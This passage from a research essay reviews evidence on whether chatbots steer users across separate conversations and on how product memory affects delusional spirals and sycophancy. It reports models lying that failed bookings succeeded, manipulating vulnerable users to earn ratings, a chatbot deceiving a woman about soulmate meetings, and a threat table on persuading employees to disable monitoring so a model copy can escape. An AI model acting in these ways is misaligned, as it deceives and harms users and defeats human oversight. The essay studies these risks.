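The effect is also much smaller than the 76% figure suggests. Each group in the second experiment had only about 20 to 25 people. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) reviewed later experiments and found a small average effect, and nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) also found small effects, even under favourable conditions.

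Continuity on the requester's side can even be a disadvantage. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second request and when. An earlier small request made people more likely to agree to the second one if it came from someone else or two days later. When the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than those who had received no earlier request.

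### Whether false beliefs last as long as true ones

The most durable result in this research comes from a chatbot that used accurate claims to argue against conspiracy theories. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. People who look up those claims afterward will usually find support for them. A false belief about a public event may fade faster, because the person who holds it is more likely to meet contrary evidence before the next conversation.

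*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans, in which a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The chatbot raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

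That correction protected the participants, but it also meant the experiments could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion at the time, and that participants largely could not tell them apart. But their follow-up figures are for whole conversations, so they do not show whether opinions based on false claims faded faster. In the earlier political experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, so the estimate of how much of the effect remains after a month comes mostly from accurate information.

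Outside evidence gives people less protection against false beliefs about their private lives. A man might read a news article that corrects a false claim about vaccines, but he won't find one showing that his sister isn't jealous of him. The false memories that Chan and colleagues' agreeable chatbot produced had not faded after a week, during which participants had no way to check the details. Acting on a private belief can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If the man becomes cold towards his sister because he thinks she is jealous, she may become cold in return, and he will bring that to the next conversation as proof.

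Researchers cannot ethically convince people that their families resent them and then check two months later whether they still believe it. They could instead follow people who already discuss such things with chatbots, and ask them to rate the relevant beliefs before and after each conversation. This would measure how well the beliefs that matter most here last, but without random assignment it would be hard to tell how much of any change came from the chatbot.

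## Whose themes return, and who sets the direction

Someone who brings the same subject to a chatbot every week may be leading the conversation. The man with the jealous sister chose to talk about her on Thursday, and a chatbot that agrees with him is following his lead. If he supplies the subject, the opinion and the wish to continue, then his growing certainty is drift, and we can learn little from his case about a system that pursues its own goals.

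The objection is serious, but readers can easily misjudge whether the user or the chatbot is setting the direction. The man raised his sister's jealousy on Thursday because the chatbot had suggested it on Monday. Anyone who read only Thursday's log would conclude that the idea was his.

### How to tell steering from drift

A better test compares people who start with opposite views. Drift moves them further apart, since each hears support for what they already think, while steering moves them both in the same direction. Suppose one person starts 30% confident of a claim and another 70%, and each hears four messages, each of which changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. A chatbot that backs whatever each person leans towards takes them to about 8% and 92%, so their average stays at 50%. A chatbot that always favours the claim takes them to about 68% and 92%, raising the average to about 80%.

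The logs of people who reported delusions can't provide this comparison, because they include only people who ended up with a false belief. They do contain signs that the chatbot pushed users toward such beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* summarises one case in which a user discussing AI sentience offered counterevidence from articles and acquaintances, and the chatbot dismissed it. A chatbot that simply agreed with the latest message would have accepted the doubts. But the same user also believed that the chatbot was suffering torment, so the chatbot may have sided with the stronger of the user's two opinions.

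### Four pathways of influence within a conversation

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues tried to measure who influences whom in such logs, using 390,447 messages from 19 people. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, which they defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as delusional.

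Their statistical model has four pathways. Delusional messages from the chatbot can make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional, and the user's can do the same to the chatbot's. Each side's messages can also affect its own later ones. For every pathway, the model keeps a running total, z, which grows with each delusional message and shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

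Here uₜ counts the delusional messages that have arrived on that pathway since the last turn, and λ is the rate of decay. A turn means a message by whichever side is under the influence. The influence halves every ln(2)/λ turns. The log-odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion are then

α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂,

where α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the total from the chatbot, z₂ is the total from the user's own messages, and each β is the strength of a pathway. An equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages.

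| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds for the next | Mean influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |

For a typical participant, the estimates of β and λ imply that a chatbot message has a 7% chance of being delusional when no influence has built up, and a 21% chance just after a delusional message from the user. The chance for a user's message rises only from about 5% to 8% after a delusional message from the chatbot. So the user has the greatest immediate effect, as the objection would predict.

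But that effect fades quickly. Only 22% of the user's influence on the chatbot remains after each turn, compared with 76% of the chatbot's influence on itself. Averaged over all messages, the chatbot's own earlier text had by far the largest influence. It multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven in about a quarter of chatbot messages. The average is high partly because the chatbots produced more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did.

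Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots were only echoing their users. When they removed the pathway from chatbot to user, their model fit the data much less well. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the difference in fit, was 2,988. If the pathway made no difference, a value above about 16 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. What the chatbot wrote therefore helps to predict what the user wrote next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

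The paper acknowledges that prediction does not prove influence. When a conversation turns to a user's theory of consciousness, both sides are likely to write delusional messages for a while, whether or not either is persuading the other. The labelling may add to the effect, because the labelling model read each message together with the three before it, so one delusional passage could affect its labels for several messages in a row. When it marked a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed only 67% of the time. The paper also reports no test of the opposite one-way model, in which users have no influence on chatbots.

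### What a new conversation removes

These results are evidence against the idea that people supply the continuity, at least within one conversation. In a long conversation, most of the continuity comes from the chatbot rereading its own text. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user's initial push.

A new, empty thread removes that text. If nothing puts it back, the user's memory is the only link to the earlier conversation. The pathway with the largest average influence is then gone, so a delusional spiral should weaken unless the user brings enough of it into the new thread. One delusional message at the start can be enough, because users strongly affect chatbots in the short run.

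The half-lives don't measure how much of the influence lasts for days, because the model resets all four totals whenever a new conversation starts. Decay in the model depends on turns rather than time, so a reply after three days in the same thread counts the same as a reply after three seconds. The model also tracks what people write, which can differ from what they believe. For example, the man could write ten messages about a recipe without changing his mind about his sister.

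Because the totals are reset, the model treats Thursday's opening message as part of the man's baseline even if Monday's chat led to it. It may understate how much a chatbot influences a user from one conversation to the next, and how much users influence themselves. Researchers could check whether the end of one conversation predicts the start of the next. But the data that Mehta and colleagues plan to release leave out timestamps, so outsiders could not tell whether the answer depends on the time between conversations.

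### A disposition shared by every copy

To steer someone across separate conversations, a model needs a source of direction that carries over from one to the next. Its weights carry over, and every copy of the model has the same ones, so a tendency built into them could push each new conversation the same way.

Models do have such tendencies. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with either a copy of the same model or a different model as the opponent. The researchers turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations between copies of one model started in much the same place as those of other models but moved towards an end state typical of that model. The pattern held when neither copy had a side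 to defend, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them.

Ko and Geiping's measure of how much these end states differ is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. They take any score above one as a sign that the end states are separate, but the formula always gives more than one if the neighbour's replies vary at all. Two models with the same end state and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

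When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. But these effects were on other models, and mostly on their style.

Some end states have more content. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols. Researchers call this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached similar end states within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there. No human took part, so no user could have led the models to these themes.

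Another explanation is that the direction comes from having two copies talk to each other. Each copy may send back a slightly stronger version of whatever its partner has just expressed, so a small bias grows. A human partner would often object or change the subject. These end states also took many turns to develop, and each new thread starts over, so someone who has a short chat each day might never see them.

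A political slant could show up in the first reply. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave models identically structured prompts on left-wing and right-wing topics. Frontier models from several companies appeared neutral but differed in how fully they engaged with each side and what they emphasised. A person who often asks about politics would then get the same slight push each time. But CAIS measured the answers, not their effect on readers, and part of the difference may come from the topics themselves, since prompts with the same structure can still raise different factual questions.

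A disposition also lasts only until the company changes the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 through the same interface in August and October 2025 and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. An unannounced update could end or redirect a campaign that relied on a fixed tendency.

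### Training on users' approval

Companies can also create a direction by accident when they train a model on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less like the lowest-rated sixteenth.

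In two of the four kinds of conversation researchers tried, the model learned to give users more of what they already wanted. It encouraged people who wanted to drink, steal or hurt someone, and it agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. From the outside this looks like drift, because the direction depends on the user.

In the other two, the model comes closer to steering users. In one, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling, and the researchers made those who went ahead rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the other, users wanted to book a trip or a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The model learned to lie that the booking had worked, or to talk users out of going. When the researchers removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped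 lying and tried to talk users out of going instead.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to them while responding properly to the other 98%. It identified the 2% from a short profile, labelled "AI Memory", that came with the user's first message. This policy is formally memoryless, because the model chose its reply from the text it was given. Without product memory, a real user would have to reveal the same information in the conversation, but people who ask for help with a personal problem often do.

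These results are not evidence that ordinary chatbots manipulate people, because Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to reward bad behaviour and tested no real users. They argue that feedback like this from a small minority of people is enough to produce the behaviour, which is plausible but leaves open how common such feedback is. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to please whoever was rating it, and steered people only when that earned a better rating.

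The experiments also provide little evidence about long campaigns, since each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model did not become significantly more harmful. But if a habit earns reward within two messages, the model can repeat it with someone who starts a new thread every day, without planning any further ahead.

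### Persuasion nobody asked for

Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when a user only wants information. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. Another language model played the user in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it very little instruction in the rest.

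Chatbots responding to Reddit posts used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 messages, although they had not been instructed to persuade. The most common techniques were appeals to logic, in 69% of messages, and framing, in 34%. Of 372 popular human replies to the same posts, 63% contained a persuasive technique and 23% appealed to logic.

The mix of techniques changed little with the user's style but differed between models and topics. Qwen3 used more affirmation and encouragement than the other models. In conversations about mental health, 53% of messages contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall. This suggests that much of a chatbot's manner comes from the model and the subject. If so, a user who returned to the same subject would meet much the same approach each time, even if the chatbot had no record of earlier chats.

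But a model that uses the same technique repeatedly isn't necessarily arguing for the same conclusion. It could appeal to logic every day and argue for something different each time, and Poungpeth and colleagues did not record which conclusion each chatbot favoured. The audit also counted sound reasoning as persuasion, and a category that includes 99.96% of all messages can't separate manipulation from ordinary help. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades anyone.

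The chatbots became more one-sided when the researchers asked them to persuade. The share of messages that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. So their default behavior differs from how they behave when they try to convince someone.

### The same themes in unconnected chats

If a model steers conversations in a direction of its own, users who have never met should arrive at similar themes. Lopez reports this pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. People with very different backgrounds began posting about the same ideas, especially a mystical "Spiral" that stood for AI unity and self-awareness. She found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. The AI personas often got their users to work on projects such as manifestos, websites and campaigns for AI rights, which most of these users did not seem inclined to start on their own.

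TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez later estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. It also cites CivAI's finding that about 30% of the personas CivAI tracked went on to organise a project.

Lopez's main evidence that users arrived at the themes separately is that some were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and thought somebody had stolen them. But people can absorb an idea from a forum and forget where they saw it. In the few full transcripts she found, users had often started with one of the "seed" prompts that circulate online. Shared prompts would produce shared themes even if the model had no disposition toward them.

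Users may also have introduced the subject. According to the Adevărul newspaper article *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie*, many cases began with a long personal conversation in which the user asked the chatbot what it believed or felt about its own existence. Lopez found that an interest in mysticism was among the best predictors of who was affected. A few personas opposed Spiralism, but she thought they were just mirroring their users, which would be consistent with drift.

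She also looked for accounts that matched a pattern, so her cases were bound to resemble one another. Most cases started with GPT-4o, which may reflect its disposition, but it was also the model most people were using. She cites an estimate that it answered 65% of ChatGPT queries at the time.

Two later findings support the view that the models are disposed to this behaviour. TechRepublic reports that Lopez brought out similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data end in August 2024. According to Adevărul, the earliest case she can identify dates from November 2024, so Gemma can't have learned the themes from posts about Spiralism. However, she produced the behaviour deliberately, so her test shows that the model is capable of it, not that it would start by itself. Posts about Spiralism also fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. About half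 of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject, so some people kept going without the model that had got them started.

GPT-4o probably had a tendency towards these themes, which certain questions from users brought out. That would be a weak form of steering. The model supplied part of the direction, but only a minority of its users pursued the themes, and many of those users had turned to them before the model did.

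### What a fixed disposition cannot do

Even a strong disposition to push users in one direction isn't a plan, because it can't put steps in order. A manipulator who wants a large favour might first ask for a small one, then a medium one, and stop if the person becomes suspicious. A model in a new thread can follow such a sequence only if the user's messages reveal how far the sequence has progressed, for example by saying "I've now told my family I'm leaving".

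An AI that keeps no record between conversations can't hold a request back until a better moment next week. But it can respond to an opportunity the user happens to mention, or name a future date and rely on the user to remember it.

Keeping a cover story consistent is harder still. Suppose a model claims to have a past and, when someone asks about it in a new thread, gives its usual answer 90% of the time. The chance that it gives that answer in all of twelve conversations is about 28%. If it gives the usual answer 99% of the time, the chance is 89%. A user can hide the problem by repeating the story in each new chat. But if the model accepts whatever story it is given, a suspicious user can easily catch it by including a false detail.

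Recovering from a setback requires some knowledge of what went wrong, which users often provide unintentionally by coming back to complain. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes a case that involves most of these abilities. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT told Micky Small, a screenwriter in California, that it had been with her through many lifetimes. She already believed in past lives but insists that she never asked it to play such a role. ChatGPT promised that she would meet her soulmate on April 27 at a nature reserve by the sea.

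Small went to look at the meeting place beforehand and couldn't find the bench the chatbot had described. The chatbot then moved the meeting to a beach a mile away, where she waited until after sunset, but nobody came. When she asked what had happened, the chatbot dropped its persona and apologised for misleading her. It soon returned to the persona and said her soulmate wasn't ready. Later it set another meeting, at a bookshop in Los Angeles at 3:14 p.m. on May 24. She went, and again nobody came. This time the chatbot admitted it had misled her twice, and she stopped believing it.

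The case shows that a chatbot can get a person to a particular place at a particular minute. Small remembered the appointments and kept them. But the times were arbitrary, since nothing was going to happen at the beach or the bookshop. A competent manipulator would not have chosen a promise that was sure to fail on a known date. The cover story broke down at the worst moment, and the chatbot's recovery worked once, largely because Small still wanted the promise to be true.

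We can't tell how much of this the chatbot did without a record of earlier conversations. Small spent more than ten hours a day with it, so some of the threads must have been long. On April 10, OpenAI had also given ChatGPT the ability to draw on past chats, though Bond does not say whether Small had this feature on. Even if the chatbot had this help, the result looked more like improvisation than a plan.

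### Harms that need a direction and harms that need a moment

How much these limits matter depends on the harm. Some harms require only repeated influence in one direction, while others require a specific person to take a specific action at a specific time.

| Harm | What it takes | Is a fixed disposition enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing certainty about a false belief | The same push in many conversations | Yes, if the person returns and retains enough |
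| Withdrawal from friends and family | The same push in many conversations | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Leaving a job or stopping a medicine | Enough of a push, then one act at any time | Possibly, because the person chooses the moment |
| Sending money to a particular account | One act with exact details | Only if something supplies the details |
| Switching off monitoring while another copy of the model escapes | The right employee, act and hour | No, unless something else coordinates them |

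Influencing many people can make up for poor timing when it doesn't matter who acts or when. Suppose a model's steady influence gives each of 1,000 employees a 1% chance of breaking a security rule at some point in a year. About ten will break it. But if an attack needs one particular employee to break the rule in one particular week, the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

A model could also combine a slow push with a single well-planned conversation. Over many separate conversations, an employee may come to trust a model because it is useful, without any copy of the model intending to build that trust. Later, one copy might have both a reason and an opportunity to ask for wider access. It would have to plan only within that conversation, and the employee would already be inclined to agree.

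## What changed when chatbots gained memory

If people can supply enough continuity by themselves, harmful cases that run for weeks should occur on products without memory, and adding memory should make little difference. The second prediction requires a stronger assumption, that people already bring back nearly everything the model could use. Evidence that memory matters would therefore count against that assumption, but not against the weaker claim that people can supply enough continuity for harmful cases to run for weeks.

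ChatGPT offers a rough test, because OpenAI expanded its memory in April 2025, at about the time when reports of delusional spirals multiplied.

### What the April 2025 update did

According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated), ChatGPT gained memory in stages. In February 2024, OpenAI began testing "saved memories", facts that a user asks ChatGPT to keep or that it picks up by itself, such as a preferred layout for meeting notes. Free and paying users had this feature by September 2024. On April 10, 2025, OpenAI added "chat history", which it describes as insights that ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones. Plus and Pro subscribers got it first. On June 3, free users began to get a lighter version that provides only short-term continuity.

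Users can switch off either kind of memory. They can also open a temporary chat, which neither uses memory nor adds to it.

The update therefore greatly expanded ChatGPT's existing memory. Someone whose spiral began in March 2025 may already have had saved memories on, while ChatGPT still could not draw on a free user's chat history in May. Before-and-after comparisons that treat April 10 as the day ChatGPT gained memory are wrong for both groups.

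### Testimony, reporting and lawsuits

Micky Small, the screenwriter whom ChatGPT sent to meet a soulmate, blames the memory change for her own spiral and for other people's, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. The dates fit her explanation only loosely. In Bond's account, the chatbot was already telling her about past lives in early April, possibly before the change, and her ten-hour days came soon afterwards. Memory may have deepened a spiral that had started without it.

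In *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, Harrison Dupré reports similar claims from other users and their families. Several people told her that after the update ChatGPT suddenly felt like a close friend who knew them. One man, whose wife believed she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT, spoke by phone with another husband in the same position. He mentioned the date of the update, and the other man said it matched perfectly. This is weak evidence because the first man supplied the date.

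The same article includes a less dramatic but more informative case, originally from *The Wall Street Journal*. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. Over the following weeks and months, it kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage, and he complained to it. He had no delusion, but ChatGPT was bringing back an old theme, which is otherwise the target's role, even though he did not want to discuss it.

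Lawsuits against OpenAI make stronger, unproven claims. The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that GPT-4o's expanded memory stored and used information across conversations to create deeper intimacy. They argue that memory, sycophancy and a human-like manner together made the product far more dangerous. Harrison Dupré reports that, in logs of Gordon's last conversation, ChatGPT refers to earlier chats about his childhood and interests. Such logs can establish that the model drew on its memory, but not what would have happened without it. OpenAI has defended its safety efforts and maintains that its newer models are less sycophantic.

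All this testimony comes from people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Millions of others received the same update, and reporters had no reason to interview those who weren't harmed.

### Why the dates cannot settle the matter

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez considered the memory update a leading possible cause of the surge she found at the start of April, partly because users credited it. But the surge came more than a week before the update's release, and she thought a March 27 update to GPT-4o was a likelier cause. OpenAI might have tested the memory feature on some users beforehand, but she doubted that it had tested it on enough users to explain the surge.

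The date of the surge also depends on what is counted. Lopez dated the moment users said their AI had awakened. Bloomberg Businessweek's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026) describes stories that arrived slowly for years, then in large numbers in the spring of 2025. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues place the surge in the summer, when newspapers published a series of cases. Press attention could have caused some of the increase by encouraging people to come forward.

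OpenAI made at least three changes in about a month: the model update of March 27, the memory release of April 10, and the very sycophantic version of GPT-4o in late April, which it soon withdrew. If beliefs build up slowly, the effect of one change can appear after the next. In the worked example with one message per conversation and no forgetting, a user's confidence passes 99% during the twelfth conversation. A user who started on March 27 would reach that point on April 7 by talking to the chatbot every day, or on April 18 by talking to it every other day. The second date is eight days after the memory release, even if memory played no part.

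The changes may also have reinforced one another. A model that flatters people can do so more convincingly if it knows a lot about them. If so, there may be no fixed share of the surge due to memory alone.

Comparing users who received the feature with those who didn't would help more than comparing dates. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reports that the first release left out users in Britain and the European Economic Area. If memory drove the surge, spirals should have increased faster among American subscribers than among British ones in the weeks after April 10. They should have increased about equally if the cause was the March model update and it reached both countries at the same time. Free users, who had to wait until June, provide a second comparison, although paying users probably use ChatGPT more with or without memory. OpenAI could make both comparisons from its own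 records.

### Earlier cases and other products

Harmful cases also occurred without ChatGPT's expanded memory. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed 18 people who had experienced delusions after using chatbots or were coping with a relative who had. Its cases include a Christian woman who decided she was a prophet and that Anthropic's Claude was like an angel. A man in Missouri disappeared after conversations with Google's Gemini convinced him he had to rescue a relative from floods.

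These cases show that ChatGPT's update was not necessary, but they don't show that the users supplied the continuity. The breaks with reality came during very long conversations, in which a model can reread much of what both sides have written. The other products may also have had some memory of their own.

Two older cases have the same problem. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after weeks of messages with a companion on Replika. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, his mother's lawsuit was the first federal case to allege that a chatbot caused a user's death. Character.AI argued that the Constitution protects the chatbot's comments as speech.

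Both apps let a user continue the same chat with the same character, so users did not have to start a new thread each day. Before counting either case as one without memory, we would need to know how much earlier text the app gave its model each day and whether it also stored facts about the user. Public accounts of the two cases focus on what the chatbots wrote. They show that harm could develop over weeks on products much less capable than today's, but not how much of the continuity came from the app.

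The evidence therefore only partly supports the first prediction. Harm occurred before memory was widely available in chatbots, but none of these cases clearly involves separate conversations that each started blank and were connected only by the person's memory. Users who paste in saved texts to restore a persona come closer, though some of them also used products with memory.

### History within one conversation

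Experiments can vary what the model receives while keeping everything else the same. Several vary the history within a single conversation, which the model receives word for word, but product memory usually gives it only a summary of other conversations.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same delusional history. A researcher had played a depressed, withdrawn user called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, during which Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The team then sent each model messages that raised clinical concerns, such as Lee proposing to stop his medication or cut off his family. The model saw either no earlier conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116 before each message. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

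GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also became significantly riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead responded more safely as the history grew. They often used the existing relationship to help the user, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes.

The condition without history resembles target-carried continuity, because the user brings a developed belief into an empty thread. Grok 4.1 Fast already had a risk score of 1.65 in this condition, and more history had no statistically significant effect on that score. When the user proposed leaving his family to concentrate on "the mission", it gave him a procedure for doing so. Starting a new thread would have done little to protect a user of Grok 4.1 Fast, but it would have helped a GPT-4o user considerably, at least until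 the user rebuilt the history.

Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without models capable of sustained continuity. Their results don't test this directly. Grok's replies show that a model can reinforce an existing delusion without a record of earlier conversation, but not that the delusion could have formed that way. The team also collected only one reply for most combinations of model, history and message, and tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the updates that people blame for the surge.

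The audit by Kirgis and colleagues shows that chatbots can behave harmfully even with product memory off. Research assistants held 20-turn temporary chats on ChatGPT's ordinary website, copying in messages from another model that played the user. Each turn's score was the sum of its harmful behaviours, rated by strength. GPT-4o averaged 7.4 and GPT-5 2.3. The two models reinforced delusions to a similar extent in the first few turns but differed widely in the second half.

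They could not test memory but suspected that it adds to the risk. GPT-4o scored 12.7 when they used it through the API that most researchers use. Nicholls and colleagues also used an API, so their scores may not match what people experienced in the app.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) used language models to imitate Reddit users in 34-turn conversations. Delusional language increased when the imitated user had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and stayed level or declined for others. This suggests that a user's starting point can matter a great deal even within one conversation. But the researchers did not vary the history or memory, and the imitation itself could have produced some of the increase.

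### Stored memory and agreement

Other experiments add or remove stored memories and measure the chatbot's replies without a real user. In one part of *PersistBench*, researchers gave five models 200 questions designed to expose sycophancy, once with the user's stored memories and once without. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in every model, but on average about 30% of replies were still judged sycophantic. That figure may be too high because the model judging the replies could see the memories in both conditions, so it might have marked a reply as pandering to a belief that the chatbot had never received.

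*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used records from 38 students who asked a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks, about 90 per student. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history.

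| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. Information about the user can't explain this, since the history contained at least as much of it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply that came with the profile may matter more. Even unrelated conversations of the same length made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

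A chatbot's memory can also preserve disagreement. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares the effects of an assistant supporting or criticising a user's mistaken view in an earlier chat. With a memory system called Zep, criticism reduced later sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7% on moral questions and from 8.5% to 3.6% on science questions. If the user had admitted the mistake, sycophancy dropped sharply with every memory system tested. The man with the jealous sister may forget by Thursday that the chatbot doubted his theory on Monday, but a stored summary might still include that doubt.

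These experiments compare a stored record with no record. Testing the argument that users supply the continuity requires another comparison, in which the user retells the past in the first message. A stored profile might add little if people retell the past fully, but a lot if they leave out details that encourage the model to agree with them.

### Memory in trials with real people

*Tailored to you* reports a five-day trial with 992 people. Participants whose chatbot had no record of earlier sessions felt closer to it with each session, by 0.15 points on average, and came to see it as more competent and more useful. Memory did not significantly change any of these trends, although participants could tell that the chatbot had information about them.

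This is good evidence for the second prediction in the case of attachment. Users' attachment built up whether or not the software kept a record, much as it did in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

The number of personal disclosures rose from session to session in every group, but about 60% faster with memory. In a task at the end, people in the memory group also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. Both results could be due to chance, because they come from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. If the effect on disclosure is real, memory and disclosure reinforce each other, because memory leads users to reveal more, which gives the software more to store.

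At the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than those in the control group, even though the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers think the instruction to personalise may explain this. As in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the effect of such an instruction is easy to mistake for the effect of memory.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past chats also changed little, with two exceptions that bear on delusional spirals. *Tailored to you* reports that memory made people more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and raised their belief in the consciousness of AI in general.

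Neither trial could have detected an effect on rare, severe harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis related to psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. At that rate, a sample of 992 would include fewer than one such person on average. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. A trial could therefore find a small average effect even if the effect on the few people most at risk were large. The participants in *Tailored to you* also discussed a new assigned topic each day, which made old themes less likely to return through memory.

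### The jobs that memory takes over

The effect of product memory differs between the five jobs in a long campaign.

| Job | What product memory adds |
|---|---|
| Storing what was established | Replaces much of the user's retelling, and may keep details or doubts that the user forgets |
| Starting the next contact | Nothing by itself, unless the product also sends messages first |
| Choosing the subject | Lets the model bring back a theme that the user has dropped |
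| Accumulating the change | Nothing directly, since the belief still has to last in the user |
| Keeping the direction | Strengthens agreement in some models, and can preserve earlier criticism |

Drift can happen without memory, but memory mostly strengthens it. A stored profile saves users from repeating themselves and may make the model more agreeable, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. GPT 5.1 became no more sycophantic with a profile, and two of the five models in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues became safer when they had evidence of how far the user's delusion had gone.

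Memory could matter more for steering that takes several steps, because a product that stores past conversations can show the model which steps it has already taken, even if the user never mentions them. None of these experiments tested a model with such a plan, so their modest average effects give little reason to think its effect would also be modest.

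## What inability arguments now have to show

The continuity a target supplies weakens some inability claims more than others, depending on which job in a campaign the model supposedly can't do. If the target can do that job, the model's inability gives little protection.

| Claim | What the target can supply | How much this weakens the claim | Evidence the claim now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
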